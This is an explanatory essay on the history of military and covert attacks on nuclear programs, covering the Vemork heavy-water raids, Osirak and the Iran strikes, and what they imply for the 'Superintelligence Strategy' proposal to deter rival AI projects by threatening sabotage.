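# Attacks on Nuclear Programs as Precedents for AI Deterrence

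## What is a counterproliferation attack, and why does it come up in debates about AI?

A counterproliferation attack is the use of force or sabotage, rather than treaties, export controls or inspections, to stop or delay another state's acquisition of nuclear weapons. An early example came in 1942, when British commandos targeted a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's atomic research. Such attacks are rare by either of two counts. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* counts seventy known operations between 1940 and 2023. This is a generous total because it includes hacking attempts against states that already had nuclear weapons, such as a Russian group's attempts on three American laboratories in 2022. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written about ten years earlier, counts only attacks on facilities and materials in states without nuclear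 weapons and finds a little over a dozen.

Counterproliferation attacks entered debates about AI in March 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that states could restrain each other's most advanced AI projects in a similar way, by threatening to sabotage them. The relevance of the nuclear record to this proposal depends on what the attackers were trying to achieve and what the attacks accomplished.

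### Two routes to a bomb

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides building a nuclear weapon into three stages: producing the fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), building it into a device, and fitting the device to a delivery system. The first stage is the hardest and, short of a test explosion, the most visible. The basic principles of weapon design have been public for decades, and a competent designer can trust a simple fission bomb without testing it. Attackers therefore mostly target the first stage. A bomb needs little material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity".

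The uranium route starts with ore. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A program turns the uranium into a gas and feeds it through centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the slightly heavier uranium-238. Each centrifuge separates very little, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium notes that it often takes several thousand of them, linked in cascades, to reach the 90% uranium-235 used in weapons.

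Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early, so a country with a stock of partly enriched uranium has already done much of it. This matters a great deal for judging attacks. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed with about 142 kilograms of uranium-238. At 20% enrichment, only 4 of those 142 kilograms are left, and at 90%, about a tenth of a kilogram. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade.

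The plutonium route requires a reactor because plutonium does not occur in nature in useful amounts. Inside the reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and part of it turns into plutonium-239. A separate reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. For weapons, the operator removes the fuel early, before unwanted isotopes build up. CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* gives a period of weeks or months, compared with years for ordinary power-plant fuel. A reactor that burns natural uranium needs no enrichment, but it does need a good material for slowing its neutrons. Heavy water is one such material, which is why the Allies were interested in the Norwegian plant.

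Reactors and centrifuge plants are quite different targets. A reactor is a large fixed building, and a young program may well have only one. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had a single chokepoint when Israel attacked them, whereas crippling Iran's program would probably have required hitting half a dozen sites. A state can put a centrifuge hall underground or build a second one in secret, and Oelrich and Barzashka, in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, judge that even moderately advanced states can make and run centrifuges.

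Both routes also pass through plants with peaceful uses. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many commercial enrichment plants could be reconfigured to produce enough material for hundreds of weapons a year. Safeguards, the IAEA's accounting and inspections, are meant to catch a state that diverts material from such plants. But they cannot stop a state from accumulating material legally and then leaving the treaty, and in 1993 they gave inspectors little power over plants that a government had never declared. An attacker therefore often acts on a state's capability and a guess about its intentions. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor while it was under safeguards.

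### Striking early, and threatening to

RAND's *Striking First* (2006) uses "preemptive" only for an attack on an enemy who seems about to strike. The textbook example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. A preventive attack responds to a more distant threat. The attacker would rather fight now than later, usually because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense but usually not a preventive one, so governments have an obvious reason to call their attacks preemptive.

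They do prefer it. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) records that the United States and Israel described their attack of February 28, 2026 as "pre-emptive". Two days later the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that his agency saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons" in Iran, a remark reported in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. On RAND's definition, then, the attack was preventive so far as the nuclear program was the reason for it. (The US Secretary of State also offered another reason, that Washington had to move before an Israeli strike set off Iranian retaliation. That is closer to preemption, but the bomb hardly comes into it.)

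Nearly every peacetime attack on a nuclear program is preventive, since a state without a bomb cannot be about to use one. RAND classifies attacks made in the middle of a war as "operational preemption". This category includes the Allied raids in Norway, Iraq's raids on Iran's Bushehr power plant in the 1980s, and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. These wartime attacks are decent evidence about what bombs do to a nuclear program, but poor evidence about whether a government at peace would risk a war to stop one.

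Deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to act, also comes in two forms. In deterrence by denial, which the Royal Australian Navy (2025) traces to the strategist Glenn Snyder in 1960, the rival holds back because it expects to fail. In deterrence by punishment, it holds back because it expects to suffer, and the Atlantic Council cites John Mearsheimer's description of threats against an opponent's population and industry. "If you build that reactor, we will flatten it" is a threat of denial, and "if you build a bomb, we will blockade your ports" is a threat of punishment. An actual attack is strictly neither, because deterrence has already failed and the attacker is removing the capability by force, although a successful raid may make the next threat easier to believe.

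### The means, and the main cases

Air strikes wreck buildings and heavy equipment in plain sight. Physical sabotage requires getting people with explosives into a plant or onto its supply route. A cyberattack targets the software that runs the machinery, as the computer worm Stuxnet did when it destroyed Iranian centrifuges. Intelligence services have also assassinated scientists and tampered with parts that a program bought abroad so that the parts would fail after installation. Horschig judges that the covert methods probably carry less risk of escalation than open strikes. They also leave doubt about who was responsible, so many attributions in any list of cases are only alleged.

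The list below follows Fuhrmann for most entries up to 2007 and Horschig for the covert campaign against Iran. It includes attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out.

- 1942–44: Allied commandos and bombers attack heavy-water production at Vemork, in German-occupied Norway, and saboteurs sink a ferry carrying heavy water away.
- Early 1960s: the Kennedy administration weighs sabotage and even tactical nuclear strikes against China's program, and holds back; China tests a bomb in 1964.
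- 1967: Egypt draws up plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, and does not use them.
- 1969: the Soviet Union contemplates striking the nuclear facilities of China, by now a nuclear power.
- 1980: Iranian jets do minor damage to Iraq's Osirak reactor.
- 1981: Israeli jets destroy Osirak.
- 1982–87: India repeatedly considers bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta.
- 1984 onward: Iraq bombs Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant several times.
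- 1991–98: the United States bombs Iraqi nuclear sites in the Gulf War, and strikes again in 1993 and (with Britain) in 1998.
- 1994: the United States considers attacking North Korea's nuclear plants and settles for a diplomatic bargain.
- 2007: Israel destroys a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria before it can start up.
- 2007 onward: Israel allegedly wages a campaign of sabotage, cyberattack and assassination against Iran's program, including Stuxnet and the killing of the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020.
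- June 2025: Israel attacks Iran, and the United States bombs three Iranian nuclear sites.
- February 2026: the United States and Israel attack Iran again, hitting nuclear and military targets and killing its supreme leader.

In that last case, a ceasefire and a June memorandum halted the large-scale fighting, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* reports that the nuclear dispute is unresolved and that both sides are trading strikes. In early December 2026, President Trump said that renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

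### Why damage is not the same as delay

The natural question about any of these attacks is how much time it bought. Call $T_0$ the date on which the program would have produced a bomb had nobody attacked it, and $T_1$ the date on which it does so, or would do so, after the attack. The net delay is

$$D = T_1 - T_0.$$

$T_0$ is a counterfactual date that nobody can observe, so historians have to estimate it from documents, interviews and the state of the plant at the time. If the government had never decided to build a weapon, there was no date to postpone. If the target gives up, or never gets a bomb for some unrelated reason, nobody observes $T_1$ either. $D$ can also be negative, because a government that reacts to a raid with more money and more secrecy may get its bomb sooner than it otherwise would have. Only the cases taken together can show how often that reaction outweighs the damage.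 Fuhrmann calls the 1981 raid a success in the sense that it destroyed the reactor, but notes that the rest of its effect is still in dispute.

Even a complete list of what an attack destroyed would not show how long it delayed the program, because the delay depends on the program's slowest part. Suppose that a state needs three more years to design a warhead it can put on a missile, and an air strike destroys an enrichment plant that takes two years to replace. If the state can do both jobs at once, and the new plant then makes its material quickly, the strike may barely delay the program. A small amount of damage can also cause a long delay if it hits the one component that nobody can replace.

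Iran since 2025 shows how much the two measures can differ. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that the strikes of June 2025 decimated the enrichment facilities at Fordow and Natanz and destroyed the metallurgy plant at Isfahan. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no repair or reconstruction at any of the damaged sites, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. Measured by equipment, that is about as thorough as such attacks get. But before the strikes Iran had some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, well past the point where most of the enrichment work is done. In an interview for the Associated Press' *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site*, Grossi said that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, where the agency believes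 tunnels hold about 200 kilograms. He had earlier estimated that the whole stock was enough for up to ten bombs, if Iran chose to make them.

So the strikes destroyed the machines but may well have left much of their output intact. They also made the result harder to measure. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that, after almost a year without access to the bombed sites, it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material there, meaning it can no longer verify where the uranium is.

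Breakout time, the figure governments quote most often, can be a misleading measure of what a strike achieves. It is the estimated time a state with a working enrichment plant would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and it is often a matter of months. It excludes the time needed to build the weapon and assumes the state is trying to get a bomb as fast as it can. A strike can lengthen breakout time from weeks to years and still produce no net delay if the government was not trying to build a bomb or has a second, hidden way to make one.

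### The proposal to do the same to AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, applies this history to AI. It argues that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. The paper predicts that rivals will therefore disable the project before it finishes, and that a state that understands this will not make the attempt. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claims that the leading AI powers are already in it. Its ladder of escalation begins with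 espionage. The second step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers steal or tamper with model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), corrupt training data, or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centers and their power plants follow, then physical strikes on the same targets, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. The top of the ladder is wider hostilities and threats against things unrelated to AI.

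Hendrycks and his co-authors use nuclear history both as evidence that states will contemplate such steps and as a source of ways to keep the standoff stable. For evidence, they cite Stuxnet, their model for covert sabotage; Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union; and American thinking about crippling China's program in the early 1960s. For stability, they want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centers, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses, and to build them far from cities, like missile silos. They also want inspections in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed over each other's territory. Critics doubt that governments would carry out the threat. Every step of the proposed escalation except the last is meant to stop a rival's AI project rather than punish the rival, so the threat is effective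 only if sabotage would delay the project long enough to matter. Of the three precedents for attack, only Stuxnet took place, and Iran continued enriching uranium after it.

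## What did sabotaging Germany's heavy water achieve?

The Allies attacked Germany's supply of heavy water four times between November 1942 and February 1944. They probably helped keep Germany from building a working reactor by the end of the war, but Germany had already given up on building a wartime bomb before the attacks began. German records therefore only partly support popular accounts, which often credit the saboteurs with Germany's failure to build either.

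### Why Germany depended on one Norwegian plant

Fission releases neutrons at about 20 million meters per second, which is too fast for a reactor that runs on natural uranium because uranium-238 tends to absorb neutrons at such speeds without splitting. *Piles of piles* (Reed 2020), a survey of some ninety early reactor experiments (then called piles), explains that a neutron slowed to a couple of thousand meters per second is over 200 times more likely to split a given uranium-235 nucleus than to be absorbed by a given uranium-238 nucleus. Even though uranium-238 outnumbers uranium-235 by about 140 to one, fission is then more common than absorption by roughly three to two, and a chain reaction becomes possible.

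Physicists call the material that slows the neutrons a moderator. It must not absorb many of them, which rules out ordinary water. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, works very well. Extremely pure graphite also works, and the Americans used it for the first chain reaction in December 1942.

Accounts differ on why Germany didn't use graphite. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how far neutrons travel through graphite before it captures them. He got 35 centimeters instead of about 50, and concluded that graphite would not work. Reed blames this error for Germany's reliance on heavy water. But according to Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed that traces of boron and cadmium had spoiled the measurement, and reported this to Army Ordnance, the weapons office in charge of the project.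 Army Ordnance then rejected graphite because purifying enough of it would cost too much. Waltham (1998), in *An Early History of Heavy Water*, also attributes the decision to cost. If they are right, Germany had a fallback if it lost its heavy water, but had chosen not to pay for it.

Heavy water was scarce because a ton of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of it. Only Vemork, near Rjukan in southern Norway, made it in quantity. The company Norsk Hydro had the world's largest plant for splitting water with electricity there, and it used the hydrogen to make fertilizer. Ordinary hydrogen comes off more readily than the heavy kind, so the water left behind slowly becomes richer in heavy water. After invading Norway in 1940, the Germans ordered Vemork to increase production from 20 liters a year to a ton. By early 1942 it was making 100 kilograms a month, according to Norsk Hydro's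 *1943*. Two German chemists proposed a second plant inside Germany at the end of 1941, but Army Ordnance preferred Norway as the cheapest option.

### The four operations

The first attempt failed. On November 19, 1942, two British bombers left Scotland, each towing a glider, with 34 soldiers aboard the gliders. The soldiers were to land on marshes west of Rjukan and blow up the plant at Vemork, but both gliders and one of the bombers crashed. *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) puts the dead at 41. Some died in the crashes, and the Germans killed the rest after capturing them. The plant lost no heavy water or production time.

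Nine Norwegian soldiers succeeded on the night of February 27–28, 1943, in Operation Gunnerside. Their leader, Joachim Rønneberg, later recalled that local contacts suggested slipping in with the night shift and killing the sentries on the bridge. His group refused, because the Germans would have shot the workers who saw it happen. They climbed through the gorge instead, got into the cellar and laid about 4.5 kilograms of explosives on the 18 cells that did the last stage of concentration, and nobody died. Waltham puts the loss at 500 kilograms of heavy water. Repairs took six weeks to two months, but production stopped for five months, presumably because the new cells had to build up the concentration again.

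That was quicker than the Allies had expected. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, demanded a heavy air raid, and on November 16, 1943, 173 American bombers attacked. They badly damaged the factory, the power station and the pipelines, and killed 21 Norwegians, but left the heavy-water cells in the cellar nearly untouched. Fuhrmann describes a setback of a few months, but according to Njølstad and colleagues, the Germans never resumed production. They decided to ship the partly concentrated stock to Germany and finish the work there. Waltham attributes this decision to fear that further raids would hit the explosives production at the same site. If so, the bombing failed as denial and worked more like punishment, since the Germans gave up making heavy water there to protect something they valued more.

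The shipment left by rail and ferry. On February 20, 1944, three saboteurs sank the ferry *Hydro* on Lake Tinnsjø, along with most of its cargo, a mixture of weak and strong concentrations of heavy water. Fourteen Norwegians and four German soldiers died, bringing the number of Norwegians killed by the bombing and the sinking to 35. Production had already stopped, and later that year the Germans took the equipment home. Their attempt to build a plant in Germany was then held up by disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben over prices and patents.

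### How close Germany came to a reactor

In 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's most famous physicist, and his colleague Robert Döpel estimated that a working reactor would need about five tons of heavy water and ten tons of uranium metal. The heavy water estimate was about right. The first heavy-water reactor, which the Americans started up at Argonne, near Chicago, in May 1944, could hold just over six tons.

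Germany received about 2.5 tons of heavy water from Vemork in all. Jomar Brun, who had helped set up production there, calculated that Germany might have received twice as much without the attacks. By his estimate, the four operations deprived Germany of about half the heavy water needed for a reactor, and without them it might have had just enough for one.

The last German pile makes the shortage look a little less decisive. Heisenberg's group built it in early 1945 in a wine cellar at Haigerloch, in southern Germany, from 1.5 tons of heavy water and about 1.5 tons of uranium. Reed cites an estimate that the pile needed to be 50 percent larger, which implies about 2.25 tons of heavy water, slightly less than Vemork had delivered over the whole war. But two rival groups had shared the deliveries, and an explosion in Leipzig in 1942 had destroyed 140 kilograms. The design was also poor. Neutrons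 need to cross about 11 centimeters of heavy water to slow down properly, but the uranium cubes at Haigerloch hung only 5 to 8 centimeters apart. Italian engineers who modeled the pile in 2009 blamed this spacing for its failure, so adding heavy water and uranium in the same arrangement might not have been enough.

Even a working reactor would have left Germany a long way from a bomb, because the amount of plutonium a reactor makes depends on its power. Each of the American production reactors at Hanford could make about 180 grams a day at 250 megawatts. The Argonne reactor ran at about 300 kilowatts. At the same yield per unit of energy, it would have made about a fifth of a gram a day and taken a century to reach the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. A reactor running at 10 megawatts, the design power of a heavy-water reactor that Canada started up in 1947, would have taken three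 years. Germany would then have had to extract the plutonium, and its scientists seem to have done little work on how to do that.

### Did the attacks stop anything?

The strongest testimony that the sabotage worked comes from Kurt Diebner, the army physicist who led one of the two reactor groups. After the war he said that Germany's stock of heavy water had barely increased by 1945, and that the loss of Norwegian production was the main reason Germany never had a working reactor. Heisenberg also claimed to have come close, as Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off* reported. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* goes much further, suggesting that the months lost at Vemork "may very well have prevented a German victory."

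The dates are strong evidence against that last claim. In December 1941, with the German army bogged down outside Moscow, Army Ordnance told its scientists that it could justify the work only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. It soon decided against expanding the project to an industrial scale. Reed treats a June 1942 meeting between Heisenberg and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, as the turning point. Walker thinks that Heisenberg exaggerated the meeting's importance after the war, and that the army had settled the question more than six months earlier. Speer himself wrote that he dropped the bomb project by the autumn of 1942, because the physicists could promise nothing for three or four years. By all of these accounts, Germany had given up on a wartime bomb before the first glider left Scotland. The historian Ole Kristian Grimnes, writing in Njølstad and colleagues,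 concludes that heavy water played no part in the decision.

Popp and de Klerk argue in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that the German scientists did no work on a bomb and were not trying for a chain reaction. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the experiment at Haigerloch, where the team watched the neutron count as they pumped in the heavy water and kept a block of cadmium ready to throw in if the reaction ran away.

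So the sabotage probably caused almost no net delay to a German bomb, because Germany was not planning to build one. Diebner's claim is more credible for the reactor, and Grimnes also thinks the shortage was plausibly one cause of its failure. But Diebner and Heisenberg both had reputations to protect, and sabotage was a more flattering explanation than bad design. Physics World's *A daring raid* calls the few months' delay in heavy-water production "one problem among many". The project also never had more than seventy scientists, and Allied bombing drove them out of Berlin.

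It is also worth asking why Vemork was a chokepoint at all. In the summer of 1942 the United States agreed to pay for a heavy-water plant at Trail, in British Columbia, where a company was already splitting water for fertilizer. The plant cost $2.8 million, began production in January 1944 and had supplied enough for the Argonne reactor by May. Germany would have found this harder, with less spare electricity and bombers overhead. Still, a government that badly wanted a bomb could have started its own plant in 1941, when its chemists proposed one, or paid to purify graphite. Against such a government the same raids might have gained a year or two, about the time it takes to build a replacement. They stopped heavy-water production for good because hardly anyone in Berlin was willing to pay for a replacement. (How quickly a determined state could replace lost chips is the equivalent question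 for an AI project.)

### What the Allies believed

The Allies knew none of this when they decided to attack. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, and Allied scientists, who were making progress toward a bomb themselves, reasoned that the Germans could be too. By May 1942 British intelligence had confirmed only that German research was continuing. It knew far more about Vemork, thanks to informants inside the plant and to Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had helped design the heavy-water works and escaped to Britain in 1941. He could tell London that the Germans were raising production, but not what the heavy water was for. With little more evidence than that, the British decided in April or May 1942 to stop the supply, attacking the part of the program they knew most about.

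Given how little was known, the first attacks were a defensible gamble, since a German bomb would have been a catastrophe and heavy water had no other obvious wartime use. The later bombing and the sinking of the ferry, the two operations that killed Norwegians, are harder to defend. Both came after the spring of 1943, when the British began to believe that the Germans had given up hope of a bomb in time for the war and were giving the research low priority. Secrecy was part of the problem. Only a small circle knew of the signs that Speer had stopped the bomb project, and nobody told Tronstad, who was advising on the raids, that a reactor could make plutonium. Some doubt also remained, and as late as November 1944 a British analysis found it "extremely difficult to form a definite opinion" about the urgency and purpose of the German work.

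Alsos, an American mission, followed the advancing armies to find Germany's nuclear scientists. In Strasbourg, in late November 1944, it captured papers that named the project's head and listed the addresses of many of its institutes. It reached Haigerloch on April 23, 1945, and found that the reactor there had never sustained a chain reaction. The Germans had hidden its heavy water in gasoline cans in a country mill and buried the uranium cubes in a field.

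Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, then made the opposite mistake. He told the American public that the Germans had imagined a bomb as a reactor running out of control and had never seriously considered plutonium. Walker shows from the wartime documents that they knew a bomb would work differently from a reactor and that it could use plutonium. They had judged, correctly, that they could not build a bomb before the war ended.

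## Did destroying Osirak delay Iraq's bomb or speed it up?

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad. For about twenty years, the raid was the standard example of a counterproliferation attack that worked. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that it had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Most researchers who have since drawn on Iraqi scientists' memoirs and interviews disagree. They think the reactor was a poor route to a bomb, and that its destruction pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret program that was a few years from success when the Gulf War began. The evidence favors their view, although it doesn't settle how much Saddam would have done without the raid.

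### What the reactor could have produced

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Reiter's 2005 paper *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. France refused and offered Osirak, a 70-megawatt reactor for testing materials. Saddam, then vice president, said publicly in September 1975 that the purchase was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

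Osirak's fuel was uranium enriched to 93%, which contains so little uranium-238 that it makes almost no plutonium by itself. To make plutonium, Iraq would have had to put natural uranium in empty positions inside the core or in a blanket around it, then reprocess it. Estimates of how much Iraq could have made this way vary widely. In the table below, the two CIA figures come from the agency's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), and Reiter collected the others. All the estimates assume that nobody stopped the work.

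| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make one bomb's worth (8 kg unless noted) |
|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | not given | 10 to 30 years (its own figure) |
| CIA, using empty positions in the core | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| An IAEA official | not given | 4 years (his own figure) |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
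| CIA, using a blanket | up to 10 kg | about 10 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid, 2004 | 25 kg | about 4 months |

Output from the American production reactors at Hanford provides a rough check on these estimates. They made about 180 grams of plutonium a day at 250 megawatts. According to Reiter, a heavy-water attachment limited Osirak to 40 megawatts. At Hanford's yield per megawatt, Osirak would have made about 10.5 kilograms in a full year at that power, close to the CIA's figure for a blanket. Even at 70 megawatts it would have made only about 18 kilograms, so Tamsett's figure looks too high.

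The CIA strongly believed that Iraq could not easily build a blanket without the French or the IAEA noticing. French technicians were to work at the reactor until 1989, filing daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms. It would also have used up fuel unusually fast, probably six core loads instead of three or four, and France supplied the fuel.

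The fuel itself was another possible source of bomb material. France sent about 12 kilograms of it in 1980, roughly half of what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. According to a US National Security Archive account, reprinted by Shafaq News as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), French officials told Washington about secret measures to make misuse harder, such as irradiating the fuel before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle. France had also developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only 7%, and wanted Iraq to accept it instead. The CIA thought that Iraq couldn't use fresh Caramel in a bomb but could still make plutonium with it.

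Defenders of the raid did not trust these controls. Shai Feldman, who defended it in 1982, pointed out that in late 1980 Iraq had shut out IAEA inspectors for a few months, saying that an Iranian air raid had made the site unsafe. Other critics said that Iraq could blind the cameras with a wartime blackout or move uranium between visits. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on in 1980 and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

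The critics argue plausibly that Iraq could have hidden a little plutonium. Hiding enough for a bomb would have been much harder, because producing it faster would have meant moving more rods and fuel in front of French staff. After 1989, with the French gone, Iraq might have expelled the inspectors and kept whatever it had made, but it would then have lost its fuel supply.

### Sabotage and two air raids

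Israel first asked France to cancel the sale. When that failed, it turned to covert methods. On April 6, 1979, explosions damaged the reactor core while it was awaiting shipment in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast. Bennett Ramberg argues in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that destroying the core completely would have delayed the reactor by years. Bombs also went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and assassins killed three scientists working for the program, including the Egyptian engineer Yahya al-Mashad. France still delivered the reactor, and the first fuel arrived in July 1980.

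Iran made the next attempt in September 1980, when its jets bombed the nuclear center in the first days of the Iran-Iraq War. The CIA reported that they had hit "only secondary buildings", according to *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025). Iraq used the strike as an excuse to shut out the inspectors, which probably did not reassure Israel.

Prime Minister Menachem Begin raised the question of bombing Osirak with his security cabinet on October 14, 1980. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, wanted to keep looking for a peaceful solution because he thought Iraq would need five to ten years to make the material for a bomb. Begin relied on the worst-case estimate of one to two years, according to *Bombs Won't Solve Iran* (Cirincione, 2005). An intelligence report mentioned in Time's *Attack* warned that Iraq might start making two or three small weapons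 within a year. Begin also wanted to strike before the reactor started up, so that the bombs would not scatter radioactive material.

The attack took less than two minutes. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian and destroyed the reactor vessel and control room, but many underground components survived with little or no damage. The UN Security Council condemned Israel, and the United States suspended deliveries of F-16s for a few months. According to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021), Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn the raid harshly but "draw the line on punishment".

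Two months later the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the bombing had set back the Iraqi program temporarily but might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons. The government later declassified the assessment, which appears in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021).

### The secret program

In September 1981 Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned on suspicion of working with the opposition. Reiter, drawing on memoirs by Jafar and other Iraqi scientists, reports that Saddam told Jafar Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel and should build it in secret. Jafar persuaded him to remain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted inspections. Jafar reportedly argued, "Better we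 stay inside and learn how to deceive them". So Iraq let inspectors confirm that Osirak was out of action while it worked on a bomb in places they were not inspecting.

With no reactor, the scientists turned to enriching uranium and tried several methods at once. One was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War. A machine sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more tightly than the uranium-238 atoms, so a collector can catch them separately. The method is slow and uses a great deal of electricity, but it suited a government that, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), wanted to rely less on foreign suppliers. Iraq also worked on centrifuges, with technology from West Germany, and on chemical enrichment, which was meant to supply the electromagnetic machines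 with partly enriched uranium.

Iraq did not give up on plutonium entirely. France considered rebuilding Osirak but declined, and in 1985 Iraq began planning a secret reactor under the name Project 182. The project never got beyond theoretical studies. At least one source says Iraq dropped it in 1988 because enrichment was taking the resources.

The secrecy worked, and in June 1983 the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. It expected that, without much more foreign help, Iraq could not make the material for a bomb before the 1990s, and even then only if someone soon sold it a large reactor. The agency closely followed Iraq's negotiations with France and Italy, but the main program no longer depended on them.

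The usual evidence that the raid sped up Iraq's program is the growth in its staff and budget, but the sources for that growth are weaker than they first appear. Reiter says the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, citing Jafar's memoir and a 2003 television interview with Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who had left for the United States. In 2000, Hamza had put the starting figure at about 500 people. He is also an unreliable source. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar", and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him, came to think he exaggerated his experiences.

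The later figures have better support. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that the inspector David Kay told the US Senate in October 1991 that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had been involved. Early estimates valued the program at about $5 billion, and later ones at double that. The program was certainly large by 1991, but it is less certain how small it was in 1981, and the raid may not explain all the growth in between. Fields describes progress between 1981 and 1987 as fitful. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* reports that Iraq said it formally decided to build weapons only in 1988, seven years after the raid.

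### How close Iraq was in 1991

The 1988 plan called for a first weapon by the summer of 1991. Iraq was far from meeting it with uranium it had enriched itself. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that eight large electromagnetic separators were in limited operation at Tarmiya, with seventeen more in preparation. Iraq declared that it had made 640 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 7.2% and 685 grams at 3%. Together these contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than a third of one percent of the amount needed for a bomb.

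But the program was growing. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected them to be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. Albright counted both centrifuges and electromagnetic separation, and estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and would have been producing enough for three a year by 1997. Both knew the program well, but their projections assume that a new and difficult technology would work roughly on schedule, so a first bomb in the second half of the 1990s seems at least as likely.

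Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's government also began a crash program to build a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Some of this was fuel that France had supplied for Osirak, which Iraq still had after the raid destroyed the reactor. The plan was to enrich about 14 kilograms of other uranium from 80% to 93% in some fifty centrifuges and combine it with the 12 kilograms from France. That would have yielded about 24 kilograms in all, almost exactly enough for one bomb.

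Some UN inspectors thought the crash program could have produced a device by mid-1991. Reiter is more skeptical because by that spring Iraq had still not built the centrifuges, learned to produce the uranium gas they needed, or solved several bomb design problems.

### Did the raid buy any time?

Without the Gulf War, Iraq would probably have had a bomb between 1993 and the late 1990s. The net delay from the raid depends on when Iraq would have had one if Osirak had not been destroyed, and most of the dispute is about that date.

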